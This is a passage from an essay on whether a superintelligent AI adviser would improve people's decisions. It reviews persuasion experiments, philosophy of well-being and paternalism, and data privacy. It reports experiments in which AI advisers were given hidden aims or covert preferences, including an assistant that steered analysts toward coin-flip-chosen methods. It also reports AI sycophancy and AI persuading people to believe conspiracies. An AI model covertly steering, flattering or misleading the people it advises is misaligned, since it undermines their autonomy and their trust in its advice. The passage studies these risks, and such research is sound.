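The tactics did not reliably make the advice more effective, and they may have made people more suspicious of it. In the purchasing decisions, 29 per cent of people who received the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13 per cent of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. An adviser that aims to mislead people might therefore be most effective if it sounds ordinary, in which case software that scans its messages for guilt trips and false deadlines would miss most of the harm.

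Participants in the experiment didn't have to buy the medicine or live with the consequences of a quarrel, so they had little reason to check what the adviser told them. People who used the neutral adviser also moved to worse options fairly often, so the hidden aim explains only part of the movement. On the other hand, the experiment may understate the adviser's influence, because Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing, and some of them might have been easier to steer.

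### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts might be harder to influence than the public, at least in their own field. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 50 professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each used Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a consultancy programme for its members.

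The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the assistant would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The assistant had instructions to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence pointed to the other one.

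Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts picked the option the assistant favoured 86 per cent of the time. A coin toss decided which option that was, so without the assistant's influence they would have picked it about half the time. One possible reading is that analysts adopted the assistant's option in 72 per cent of cases and chose independently in the other 28 per cent, matching it by luck in half of those.

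Analysts who had stated a preference before the assistant made its argument switched in 60 per cent of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the influence was strong on all four choices, with agreement ranging from 81 per cent on which farms to include to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity.

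When the analysts later justified their choices, 77 per cent used the assistant's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's, although the assistant had influenced them about as much as it had influenced everyone else.

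The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the assistant preferred expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it preferred the alternative. If the two groups were equally large, the difference is four or five people. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports the statistical tests for the overall recommendation, which also included the option of extending the trial period. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the assistant had no effect, was 0.037 in a simple comparison. In the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between the analysts, it was 0.069, above the usual limit of 0.05. Both tests covered an effect in only one direction, and allowing for either direction would roughly double the two values, putting both above 0.05.

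Anthropic's researchers thought the final recommendation moved less because the analysts were by then comparing a numerical result with a fixed target, a 3 to 4 per cent improvement in productivity. This suggests that a council could partly protect itself by deciding, before it hears any advice, what result would justify relocation, though the adviser could still influence the methods that produce the result.

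The experiment covered only one task, and the researchers had made the assistant's preferences stronger than normal. Every option was also defensible, so an analyst who accepted a sensible argument for one had not necessarily stopped thinking. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the assistant could have led anyone into a serious mistake. Using it may have helped analysts avoid serious errors. Three of the 50 analysts made them, compared with six of another 11 who had chosen to work without AI, although those 11 had less experience on average.

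In five experiments with 3,132 people, released in July 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues tested how people respond to bad AI advice. According to TecnoAndroid, participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

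Even a harmless preference could matter if many people consulted the same adviser. Suppose 100 research teams must choose between two defensible methods. Without AI they might split evenly, and readers would see that the answer depends on the method. If all of them used an assistant with the same preference and followed it as often as Anthropic's analysts did, 86 would choose one method. Their results would agree much more closely, and a government might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

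### What personal data add

An adviser with unrestricted data access would know far more about its listeners than any of these systems did. Experiments since 2024 have produced conflicting results on how much knowing more about people helps an AI persuade them.

Some studies found that AI is more persuasive when it tailors what it says to the person. *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages that did not fit the reader. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) studied short online debates involving 900 people. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people.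 Without those facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human debater.

Larger studies of political opinion found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested GPT-4 messages on more than 8,000 people. Messages tailored to the reader's background and politics raised agreement by 4.8 points and generic ones by 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon described a much bigger study in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed several hundred political topics with 19 language models, and their opinions moved by about 10 points on average. Giving the models people's attitudes and demographic details added only about 0.4 points. Instructing the models to include more facts increased the shift considerably more.

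The experiments from 2026 do not show whether knowing more about people helps an AI adviser steer their decisions. Sabour and colleagues gave every adviser a profile of its user's personality, so their results can't show what difference the profiles made. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic when they had a user's profile, but sycophancy could please people without changing their minds.

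There is no good evidence that an AI system becomes more persuasive as it gets more data about a person, but the studies covered only a very small part of the range of data it could have. They gave the system a short profile or a few questionnaire answers, and none compared that with years of someone's messages, purchases and medical records.

The number of claims may explain why a short profile adds so little. Suppose each claim about relocation has an independent 5 per cent chance of persuading a particular resident. An adviser that can make only one claim will choose one that works 5 per cent of the time if it knows nothing about her, and every time if it knows her perfectly. With 37 claims, an adviser that knows nothing about her has an 85 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁷) of making at least one that works, so perfect knowledge can add only 15 percentage points. On this account, personal data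 would matter most when the adviser has very little of someone's time, as in a text message or a single remark before a vote.

Data could also help an adviser steer people in ways these experiments did not test. The adviser could choose when to speak, for instance by bringing up relocation the morning after a resident's basement floods. It could also pick out the few people easiest to influence, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. If a council is evenly divided, knowing which councillor to try to persuade could matter more than having slightly better arguments for all of them.

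### Attention, competition and time

Simon doubts that persuasive AI will make as much difference in practice as some people claim. He observed that the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas in ordinary life the hard part is getting people's attention. If a campaign offered everyone in a city a conversation, 2 per cent accepted, and each of them moved by 12.9 points, average opinion in the city would move by only about a quarter of a point.

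Cost estimates also suggest a fairly modest advantage for AI. Simon cited an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the expense of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

Hackenburg and colleagues listed further barriers. Messaging services may block automated accounts. Listeners might learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, although studies have not so far found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Participants were also talking to strangers, and an AI system might have less of an advantage over a friend or family doctor. In a real campaign, other people would argue the opposite case. If both sides had equally good AI systems, much of the effect might cancel out, but the companies supplying them would gain power because they could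 decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

Persuasion also fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

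These are good reasons to expect unsolicited political persuasion to have less effect than the laboratory results suggest, but they apply less to an adviser. People would bring it their questions, so it would already have their attention, and the UK AI Security Institute's trial suggests that many would follow its advice. Someone who consults a single trusted adviser may also not hear opposing arguments.

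Fading matters less when people act soon after receiving advice. If the council votes for relocation on the evening of the adviser's presentation, the councillors may return to their old opinions over the following year, but the city will already have signed the contracts.

An adviser could also talk to the same person repeatedly. If the effect of a conversation fades at a steady rate, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months is a loss of about 17 per cent a month. If every monthly conversation added another 12.9 points, the total effect would level off at around 74 points. That is implausible because most people don't have that far to move and later conversations would presumably add less than the first. But the real figure could lie almost anywhere between 12.9 and 74, and Hackenburg and colleagues named repeated conversations as a subject for future research.

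### Extrapolating to a superintelligence

A superintelligence by definition has better social skills than any person, so under similar conditions it should be able to persuade people at least as well as the systems in these experiments. Current systems already beat champion debaters in writing, so being good at arguing would not protect a person.

It is much harder to say how much further a superintelligence could go. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each doubling of the number of claims was associated with roughly the same gain in persuasion. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and moved people 4.2 points further, or 2.6 points per doubling. If that trend continued, an adviser that made 74 claims instead of 37 would gain only another 2.6 points. The AI systems were already writing about 1,900 words per conversation. An ordinary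 reader would need about 16 minutes to read twice as many, so a superintelligence could gain little by writing more. It would have to find better arguments or better ways of presenting them.

Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI could become. About half of the participants who opposed a proposal still did not support it after talking to the AI. Some of them may have had values or interests that no argument would change, while others might have been persuaded by an argument that present systems could not find. In the study of 19 models that Simon described, larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. That pattern might not hold for a system far more capable than any of them.

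The experiments also leave out the conditions in which an adviser would probably have the most influence. They lasted minutes or hours, used text and mostly dealt with opinions or imaginary choices. An adviser might speak aloud to someone it has known for 20 years, after being right about their job, their illness and their children. That history could make people trust it far more than they trust a stranger in a chat window. But people might also be more careful when their own house is at stake than when they are rating a policy for about £12 an hour. The results don't show which effect would be larger, so they don't support claiming either that a superintelligence could make anyone do anything or that its influence would stay at about 13 points.

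### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can help people believe what is true. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average. A professional fact-checker rated 99 per cent of a sample of the model's claims as true.

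The change had not noticeably faded two months later, though about a third of it would have disappeared at the steady rate of 17 per cent a month. Persuasion may last longer when it addresses the particular evidence behind someone's belief than when it gives general arguments for a policy, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to establish that.

This looks like the kind of help supporters hope for. The model used rational persuasion and answered each person's own version of the theory. If a rumour spread through the low districts that relocation was a plot by property developers, the adviser could do the same for every resident who had heard it.

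The adviser could also start the rumour. In later work, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues showed that conversations with AI can increase belief in conspiracies as well as reduce it. The adviser would seem fluent and well informed to a resident whether it was spreading the rumour or correcting it. If she was no better at spotting false claims than the participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, what she came to believe would depend largely on what the adviser was trying to achieve.

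## Whose standard of a better decision counts, and when help becomes paternalism

Even if the adviser wants only to help, never lies and forecasts correctly, premise 2 still requires a standard for calling one decision better than another. Premise 4 also requires that people who take the advice still make their own decisions. Both requirements are hardest to meet when a decision would change what the person wants.

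Dora, for example, is 55 and repairs wooden boats in the yard her father built in the low districts. Under a voluntary scheme, the city offered her a flat inland and a job teaching carpentry, but she refused. Her yard stands on high ground, so flooding does not affect her choice, and nobody else will suffer if she stays. The adviser correctly predicts, and tells her, that if she moved she would come to love her students and neighbours and within five years would be glad she had left. She believes the forecast and still refuses, because she does not want to become someone who is happy without the yard. Predicting a life this well may never be possible, but the example assumes it is so that only the question of value remains.

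### Three standards for a person's good

The simplest standard is what a person wants now, and by that standard Dora should stay. But people sometimes want things because they are mistaken. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass that they think holds water but actually holds bleach. An adviser that followed only a person's present wants would pass them the glass.

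Informed preference avoids this problem, because someone who knew about the bleach would not want to drink it. The philosopher Richard Brandt (1979) counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which he roughly described as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995).

It is less clear what this test implies for Dora. She already knows the relevant facts and still wants to stay. But if she pictured life inland vividly every day for a year, her aversion to it might fade. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) discussed Brandt's similar case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him, and Velleman thought cognitive psychotherapy might well remove that feeling. Dora could reasonably ask whether such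 a process would correct a mistake or only wear down an attachment.

On a third view, some things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whatever they want. This explains why a drug that made someone content with a miserable life would not make that life good. Moving would bring Dora more friends, while staying would let her continue the work she is proudest of. To recommend either, the adviser would need a list of goods and a way of weighing them, and it might conclude that what is best for Dora is something she will never care about.

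In many decisions the three standards agree. Someone with a treatable infection usually wants to recover, would want to if better informed, and will be healthier after recovering. The adviser could do much good in such cases without settling which standard is right. The standards disagree mainly over choices that change the person who makes them, such as having a child, adopting a religion or leaving a lifelong occupation.

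### Railton's ideal adviser

Peter Railton proposed the best-known version of informed preference in 1986. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes a passage in which he imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about A's own constitution, history and circumstances. The result is A+, and in his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position.

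The last step is there because A and A+ need different things. As crazy88 explains in their post, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and so doesn't want to look it up. Railton therefore asked what A+ would advise A, not what A+ would want for itself.

A superintelligent adviser might seem well suited to working out what A+ would say. Bostrom relies on a similar idea when he suggests that people ask it how they would value something after very long reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed basing a powerful AI's goals on what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

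A commenter on the post described how a machine might start to calculate it. The machine would accurately model how a person decides, separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with more accurate ones and run the model again. In the bleach example, the corrected model would choose water. The commenter expected the main difficulty to be that human decision-making is too messy to yield coherent values so neatly.

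Dora's beliefs are already true, so replacing them with true ones would change nothing. To end up recommending that she move, the adviser would have to change something else about her, perhaps by simulating five years of life inland.

### The objections of Sobel and Rosati

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel published four objections to accounts like Railton's, which crazy88's post summarises. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many fully informed versions of them, and these may disagree. Suppose Dora scores each life out of ten at different times:

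| Who is judging | Staying | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Dora now | 8 | 3 |
| Dora after five more years at the yard | 8 | 3 |
| Dora after five years inland | 5 | 9 |

Staying scores higher than moving, by 7 to 5, if all three judgements count equally, and by 6.5 to 6 if only the two later ones count. But if each life is scored only by the Dora who has lived it, moving scores higher, by 9 to 8. The adviser could predict every number in the table correctly and still not know whether to recommend staying or moving.

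Sobel also argued that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one may prevent them from experiencing another without bias. A fully informed Dora would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would work, because once she remembered both lives she might no longer be able to value either as she did while living it, and the process might drive her mad. Finally, he objected that someone with such powers might see the real Dora as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the real Dora would be better off dead.

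Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubted that the idea of a fully informed person makes sense, because what people can appreciate depends partly on their character. To understand what the yard means to someone who has never wanted anything else, the ideal Dora would need to be just as single-minded, but then she might not be able to appreciate life inland as her later self would. If the ideal Dora were given a different character to solve this problem, the real Dora could ask why a stranger's advice should determine what is good for her.

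Defenders have several replies. The post by crazy88 points out that an AI system only needs a good estimate of what people value, whereas Railton was trying to say what a person's good is. It suggests simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote and bargain like a parliament. Since each version lives only one life, none has to forget anything. But the result may depend on which versions are included. The three Doras above would vote two to one for staying, while the two later ones alone would tie.

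Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, argues that Sobel demands too much by requiring the ideal judge never to make a mistake, since people compare lives imperfectly all the time. A commenter there added that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If some informed versions of Dora prefer one life and some prefer the other, perhaps neither is better for her.

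David Enoch (2005) raised a different difficulty, which a reader quoted in the comments on Gwern's post. A watch needs a good battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if things are good for Dora because she wants them, it is unclear why her better-informed wants should count for more. If they count for more because they more reliably match what is good for her, then something other than her wants makes it good.

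A modest version of informed preference seems easiest to defend. The adviser would correct a person's factual mistakes, point out overlooked consequences and give them time to think, but would not remake their character. By that standard, Dora should stay. Premise 2 then holds for many ordinary decisions, but for some of the most important ones the adviser could only describe how different versions of the person would judge the result.

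### Interfering with means and with ends

Whether Dora should move is a separate question from what the adviser may do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and solely because the actor believes this will be good for them. The adviser would interfere with Dora's choice if it secretly persuaded her bank to refuse a loan so that the yard had to close, but not if it told her that she would love life inland.

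Soft paternalists believe the state may interfere only when necessary to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows what they are doing. In an example from John Stuart Mill, someone is about to cross a damaged bridge and there is no way to warn them. A soft paternalist would hold them back long enough to find out whether they knew about the damage. If they did and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would let them go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop them.

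Paternalists also differ over which mistakes justify interference. Weak paternalists would interfere only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. They would make a driver wear a seat belt if he cares more about safety than convenience. Strong paternalists would also override ends they consider mistaken or irrational, so they would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she really preferred the wind in her hair to her safety.

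Dora's aim is to keep this particular yard, so forcing her to leave it would be both hard and strong paternalism. Advice to move would concern her means if she wanted only to work with wood for as long as possible and had overlooked the damage that the cold yard was doing to her hands. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes standards a person could come to accept as authoritative by deliberating from those she could accept only after some "nonrational conversion", or not at all. Dora has already deliberated, and five years of new friendships would change her mind where further argument would not, so the adviser would be judging her by an external standard.

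A superintelligence could stretch soft paternalism to permit almost anything. Everyone is ignorant compared with such an adviser, so it could always find a fact that a person had not considered and call their choice uninformed. To prevent this, a choice would have to count as informed when the person knows the facts that matter to their own reasons, as Dora does.

A strict rule against interference can also do harm. One of OpenAI's published rules told its models to try to prevent imminent danger without being judgemental or prescriptive about the solution. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had language models assess how well other models obeyed such rules. The assessors marked some replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Someone who asks how to help a person whose heart has stopped already has a clear aim, and detailed instructions help them achieve it.

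### Mill's argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Someone's own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, found two kinds of argument behind this principle, one based on the results of interference and the other on the value of free choice itself.

The argument from results is that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances best, so others who interfere will probably do it badly. Dworkin thought this creates only a presumption against interference, because there may be exceptions. An adviser that understood Dora better than she understood herself would be a major exception.

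Mill's other argument applies even if the adviser is always right. He compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use, and said that people who let others choose their plan of life need no ability except imitation. He accepted that someone might be guided along a good path without choosing it, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" The encyclopedia quotes a related remark, that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own.

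A supporter of the adviser can answer that choosing for oneself is only one good among others. Few people would let a friend drink bleach to give him practice at making decisions, and Mill himself would have stopped people from selling themselves into slavery, since that would end their freedom to choose. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) stated the basic case for interfering, which is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Others defend only interference that everyone would accept in advance. For example, people who know they sometimes become depressed might agree to let others stop them from killing themselves while they get treatment.

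None of these replies makes a good case for moving Dora against her will. She isn't in danger, she will remain free if she stays, and it is hard to see why people would agree in advance to let someone change what they love most whenever they would later be grateful.

### Nudges that adapt to each person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called their defence of nudges libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because people keep all their options, and paternalistic because it tries to make them better off by their own standards. For example, employees often fail to join a pension scheme they would like to join. If the employer enrols them automatically and lets them leave easily, more of them save. Thaler and Sunstein also argued that every form must have some default.

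The pension example works because most employees already want to save. Dora doesn't want to move, so enrolling her in a scheme by default would not serve an aim she has. The adviser could appeal to the aims she would have in five years, but then it could justify a nudge by preferences that the nudge had created. The same argument could be used to defend the film adviser that gave its user a taste for formulaic thrillers.

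The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2017) argued that nudges become more troubling when software adapts them to each person's data, and she called these adapted nudges hypernudges. A cafeteria layout that nudges customers is the same for everyone, and a customer who dislikes it can point it out to others. A hypernudge responds to what one person does, sends data about that person back to its designer, and changes again as the designer learns from other people. Yeung did not think a privacy notice and a consent button could make this legitimate.

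The adviser might notice that Dora reads messages about teaching more slowly than messages about flats. It could mention a promising apprentice on days when she feels lonely at the yard, and keep using whichever wording made her hesitate. Every message might be true, and nobody else would see the same sequence. The experiments on personal data described earlier do not show that this would work, but Dora would have reason to object even if the attempt failed.

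Adaptation can be acceptable. A satellite navigation system changes its instructions at every wrong turn, and drivers are glad of it because they chose the destination. The adviser could likewise adapt its help with Dora's accounts or her backache as often as necessary. Yeung's objection is strongest when somebody else has chosen the goal, or when the person can't find out what it is.

### Withholding facts for someone's own good

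An adviser could also be paternalistic about what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he actually died horribly. Withholding information that a person has a right to know can be paternalistic too. Alvin Goldman (1991) used the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling the evidence people see in order to improve their beliefs. Courts do this when they keep a jury from hearing about a defendant's earlier crimes, in case the jurors give them too much weight.

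Suppose three in ten people who moved inland regret it, but the adviser knows Dora would not. It also knows she will remember the regrets and ignore its explanation of why her case is different. If it leaves out the figure, her belief about her own future will be more accurate. Goldman's example of courts excluding evidence suggests that this can sometimes be reasonable, but courts follow public rules that both sides' lawyers can dispute. Dora could not dispute an omission she did not know about.

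Even a completely open adviser has to choose whether to say that seven in ten people are happy inland or that three in ten regret moving. It could reduce the influence of the wording by giving both versions and showing Dora anything she asked for. People may also ask not to be told something, such as their own risk of an incurable disease that runs in their family. An adviser that keeps quiet at their request is not being paternalistic, because they have consented.

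### When deference is justified

Dora may choose to follow the adviser without any pressure. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by weighing those reasons themselves. Dora wants to protect her lungs from varnish fumes. If the adviser knows far more chemistry than she does, she will protect them best by following its instructions on ventilation.

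Raz added that the instruction should replace the person's own weighing of those reasons. If Dora treated the instruction as one more consideration and often overruled it, she would lose most of the benefit. In the earlier figures, people who accepted only 80 per cent of a nearly perfect adviser's corrections made about 60 times as many mistakes as the adviser.

In later work, Raz restricted his account to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Ventilation is clearly one of these. Whom to marry probably isn't, and most people would say the same of Dora's choice about the yard. Raz's account therefore supports deferring to the adviser on many technical questions, but does not require people to defer on every decision in their lives.

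A common worry about deference is that people lose skills they no longer use. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, cites research linking heavy use of satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found growths that can become cancerous in 22 per cent of patients, down from 28 per cent before. The study was observational, so the drop may have had another cause.

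Losing a skill is not always serious. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, gave the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They thought such a loss reduces people's power over their lives only if they need the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on that judgement. Dora could probably do without knowing the chemistry of varnish. But if she stopped asking herself what she cared about, the adviser would have less and less information about the aims it was trying to serve.

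Deference could also make people's choices more alike. Suppose 10,000 residents have to decide whether the soil inland is safe for growing food. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, about 1,000 of them will be. If they all follow an adviser with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected number falls to 100. But there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody is wrong and a 1 per cent chance that everybody is, in which case no neighbour will have made a different choice that might reveal the mistake. The adviser could also predict Dora's happiness only because other people had made unusual moves before her, perhaps against good advice. If everyone followed its recommendations, it would learn much less about the lives it never recommended.

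Philip Pettit's theory of freedom raises a problem that even perfect advice would not remove. He holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he discussed Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do nearly anything she likes, but he could withdraw his permission at any time, so she depends on his goodwill.

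If a city could no longer run its hospitals or plan its budget without the adviser, the people who controlled the adviser would have similar power over the residents, because they could change its instructions or cut people off, even if they never did. Advice alone gives them less power than a nineteenth-century husband had, as long as people can manage without it. Piumsomboon's *Self++*, a design blueprint for AI assistants, would guarantee users the right to endorse, contest and override what the system does. On Pettit's account, people would also need a way to stop those who control the adviser from taking that right away.

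### An adviser that works from the user's own values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) proposed an AI adviser that would let people set their own goals. As Erler and Müller (2025) described it in *AI as IA*, users would state their moral values, and the system would use its superior ability to process information to work out what those values imply. For instance, someone who cared about animal suffering and local jobs could ask which groceries to buy without investigating every farm.

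If Dora listed independence, craftsmanship and loyalty to her father, such an adviser would presumably tell her to stay. This fits the modest version of informed preference well. But people rarely state everything they care about or how much each thing matters to them. When Dora's loyalty to her father conflicts with her wish to see her grandchildren more often, the adviser has to ask her which matters more or decide for her. It would also serve a cruel person's values as faithfully as a kind person's unless its designers set limits, and those limits would come from them, not the user.

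Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) preferred an AI system that asks questions as Socrates did, to make people think more carefully. It might ask Dora whether her father would have wanted her to keep the yard, or what she would miss if the college job went to someone else. She would exercise her own judgement, but the process would be slower, and useless in an emergency. The choice of questions can also steer people, and both of these encourage Dora to think about leaving.

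Erler and Müller warned that a company might program either kind of adviser to favour its own interests. They recommended that advisers always justify their recommendations in detail, and suggested that advisers could be certified, as some human advisers are.

### What people hand over to Claude

Some people already hand over value judgements to AI systems. Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered if their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgements were not really their own, or their actions did not match their values. A conversation seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when a user asked Claude for a moral verdict or the exact words of a message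 to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculated that this would amount to 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total. Cases in which Claude might seriously distort a user's value judgements or actions were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

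When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, they found potential disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. In one common pattern, users asked Claude whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its confident verdict. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

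In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, and these users often said they regretted it. But ratings were above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Approval afterwards is therefore a poor test of whether advice was good, which is another reason not to rely on Dora's future gratitude.

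The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-point scale from none to severe, and the researchers reported that over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one point of a human's, a wide margin for so short a scale. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually could not tell what people did next. Asking for a moral judgement is also not necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues accepted that people may defer to others for good reasons, and Raz would ask whether the users acted better on their own reasons as a result. The study shows that people delegate personal decisions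 to AI systems and often like doing so, but it does not show how many would have decided better alone.

### The price of the data

The adviser had to read Dora's messages, her medical file and perhaps the diary on her phone to predict that she would love life inland. Collecting such data may harm or wrong people before the adviser says anything, though supporters usually count unrestricted data access as a pure advantage.

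Dora cannot give informed consent to every future use of her records, because nobody knows what a superintelligence will infer from them. Her consent would not be enough even if she could give it, since her messages also contain her friends' secrets. In 2018 the police in California identified a serial killer from DNA that some of his distant relatives had put on a genealogy website. Few people regret that result, but it shows how much the data one person shares can reveal about others who never agreed to it.

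Helen Nissenbaum, one of the philosophers who defined manipulation as hidden influence, argues that privacy depends on whether information is shared in ways that fit the setting it came from. A patient tells a doctor about her drinking on the understanding that her employer won't hear about it. Giving an adviser access to all data removes all such boundaries, even if it never repeats what it learns.

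People also behave differently when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in June 2013, even though reading the articles was legal. In the Kenyan experiment, people changed their phone use to earn money, but someone who fears being watched may stop looking things up. If Dora knew that the adviser read everything, she might never write to a friend that she sometimes hates the yard. She would lose a private place to try out the thought, and the adviser would have less evidence of how she feels.

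A spam filter that scans someone's email and forgets everything but the junk is arguably not very intrusive. That defence is much less convincing for a system that understands their diary and uses it to influence them. The moral adviser that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed in 2015 would also monitor its user's body and mental state, to warn them when tiredness or bias was affecting their judgement. Some people might find that useful, but whoever controlled the system would have the kind of power over them that concerns Pettit, even if nobody ever misused it.

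The adviser could still be useful with less of this data. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude's users through a system that grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so the researchers did not have to read private messages. The council could likewise use totals for the flood plan, since it needs to know how many residents would move but not what any of them wrote in a diary. Personal advice needs more detail, but data has value only if it could change the choice. Dora could show the adviser her accounts when she wanted help with them and keep her diary private. Its advice about the yard would be less accurate, but she had already decided to stay after hearing a perfect forecast.

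## How people could check an adviser that knows more than they do

Dora could weigh the forecast because the example assumed it was perfect. In real life she would have to judge whether to believe it, and a council would have to do the same with a flood plan. Premise 5 is that people could tell whether the other four are true. How convincing the adviser sounds is a poor guide, because participants in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims.

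### Answers people can check now, later or never

People can check some answers as soon as they get them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a reader or a computer program can check a mathematical proof line by line without being able to come up with it.

People can check a forecast only after the event, and they can never directly observe what a rejected policy would have done. For the same reason, a warning is hard to check once people have acted on it. If the adviser says a dam will burst unless the city drains the reservoir, and the city drains it, the dam survives whether or not the warning was right.

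The flood plan raises questions of all these kinds, and one that no observation could answer:

| Question | When people can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the plan stay within the budget and the supply of steel? | At once |
| How many households will sign up in the first year? | After a year |
| How often will the new district flood in the next sixty years? | After sixty years |
| Would the barrier have served the city better? | Never |
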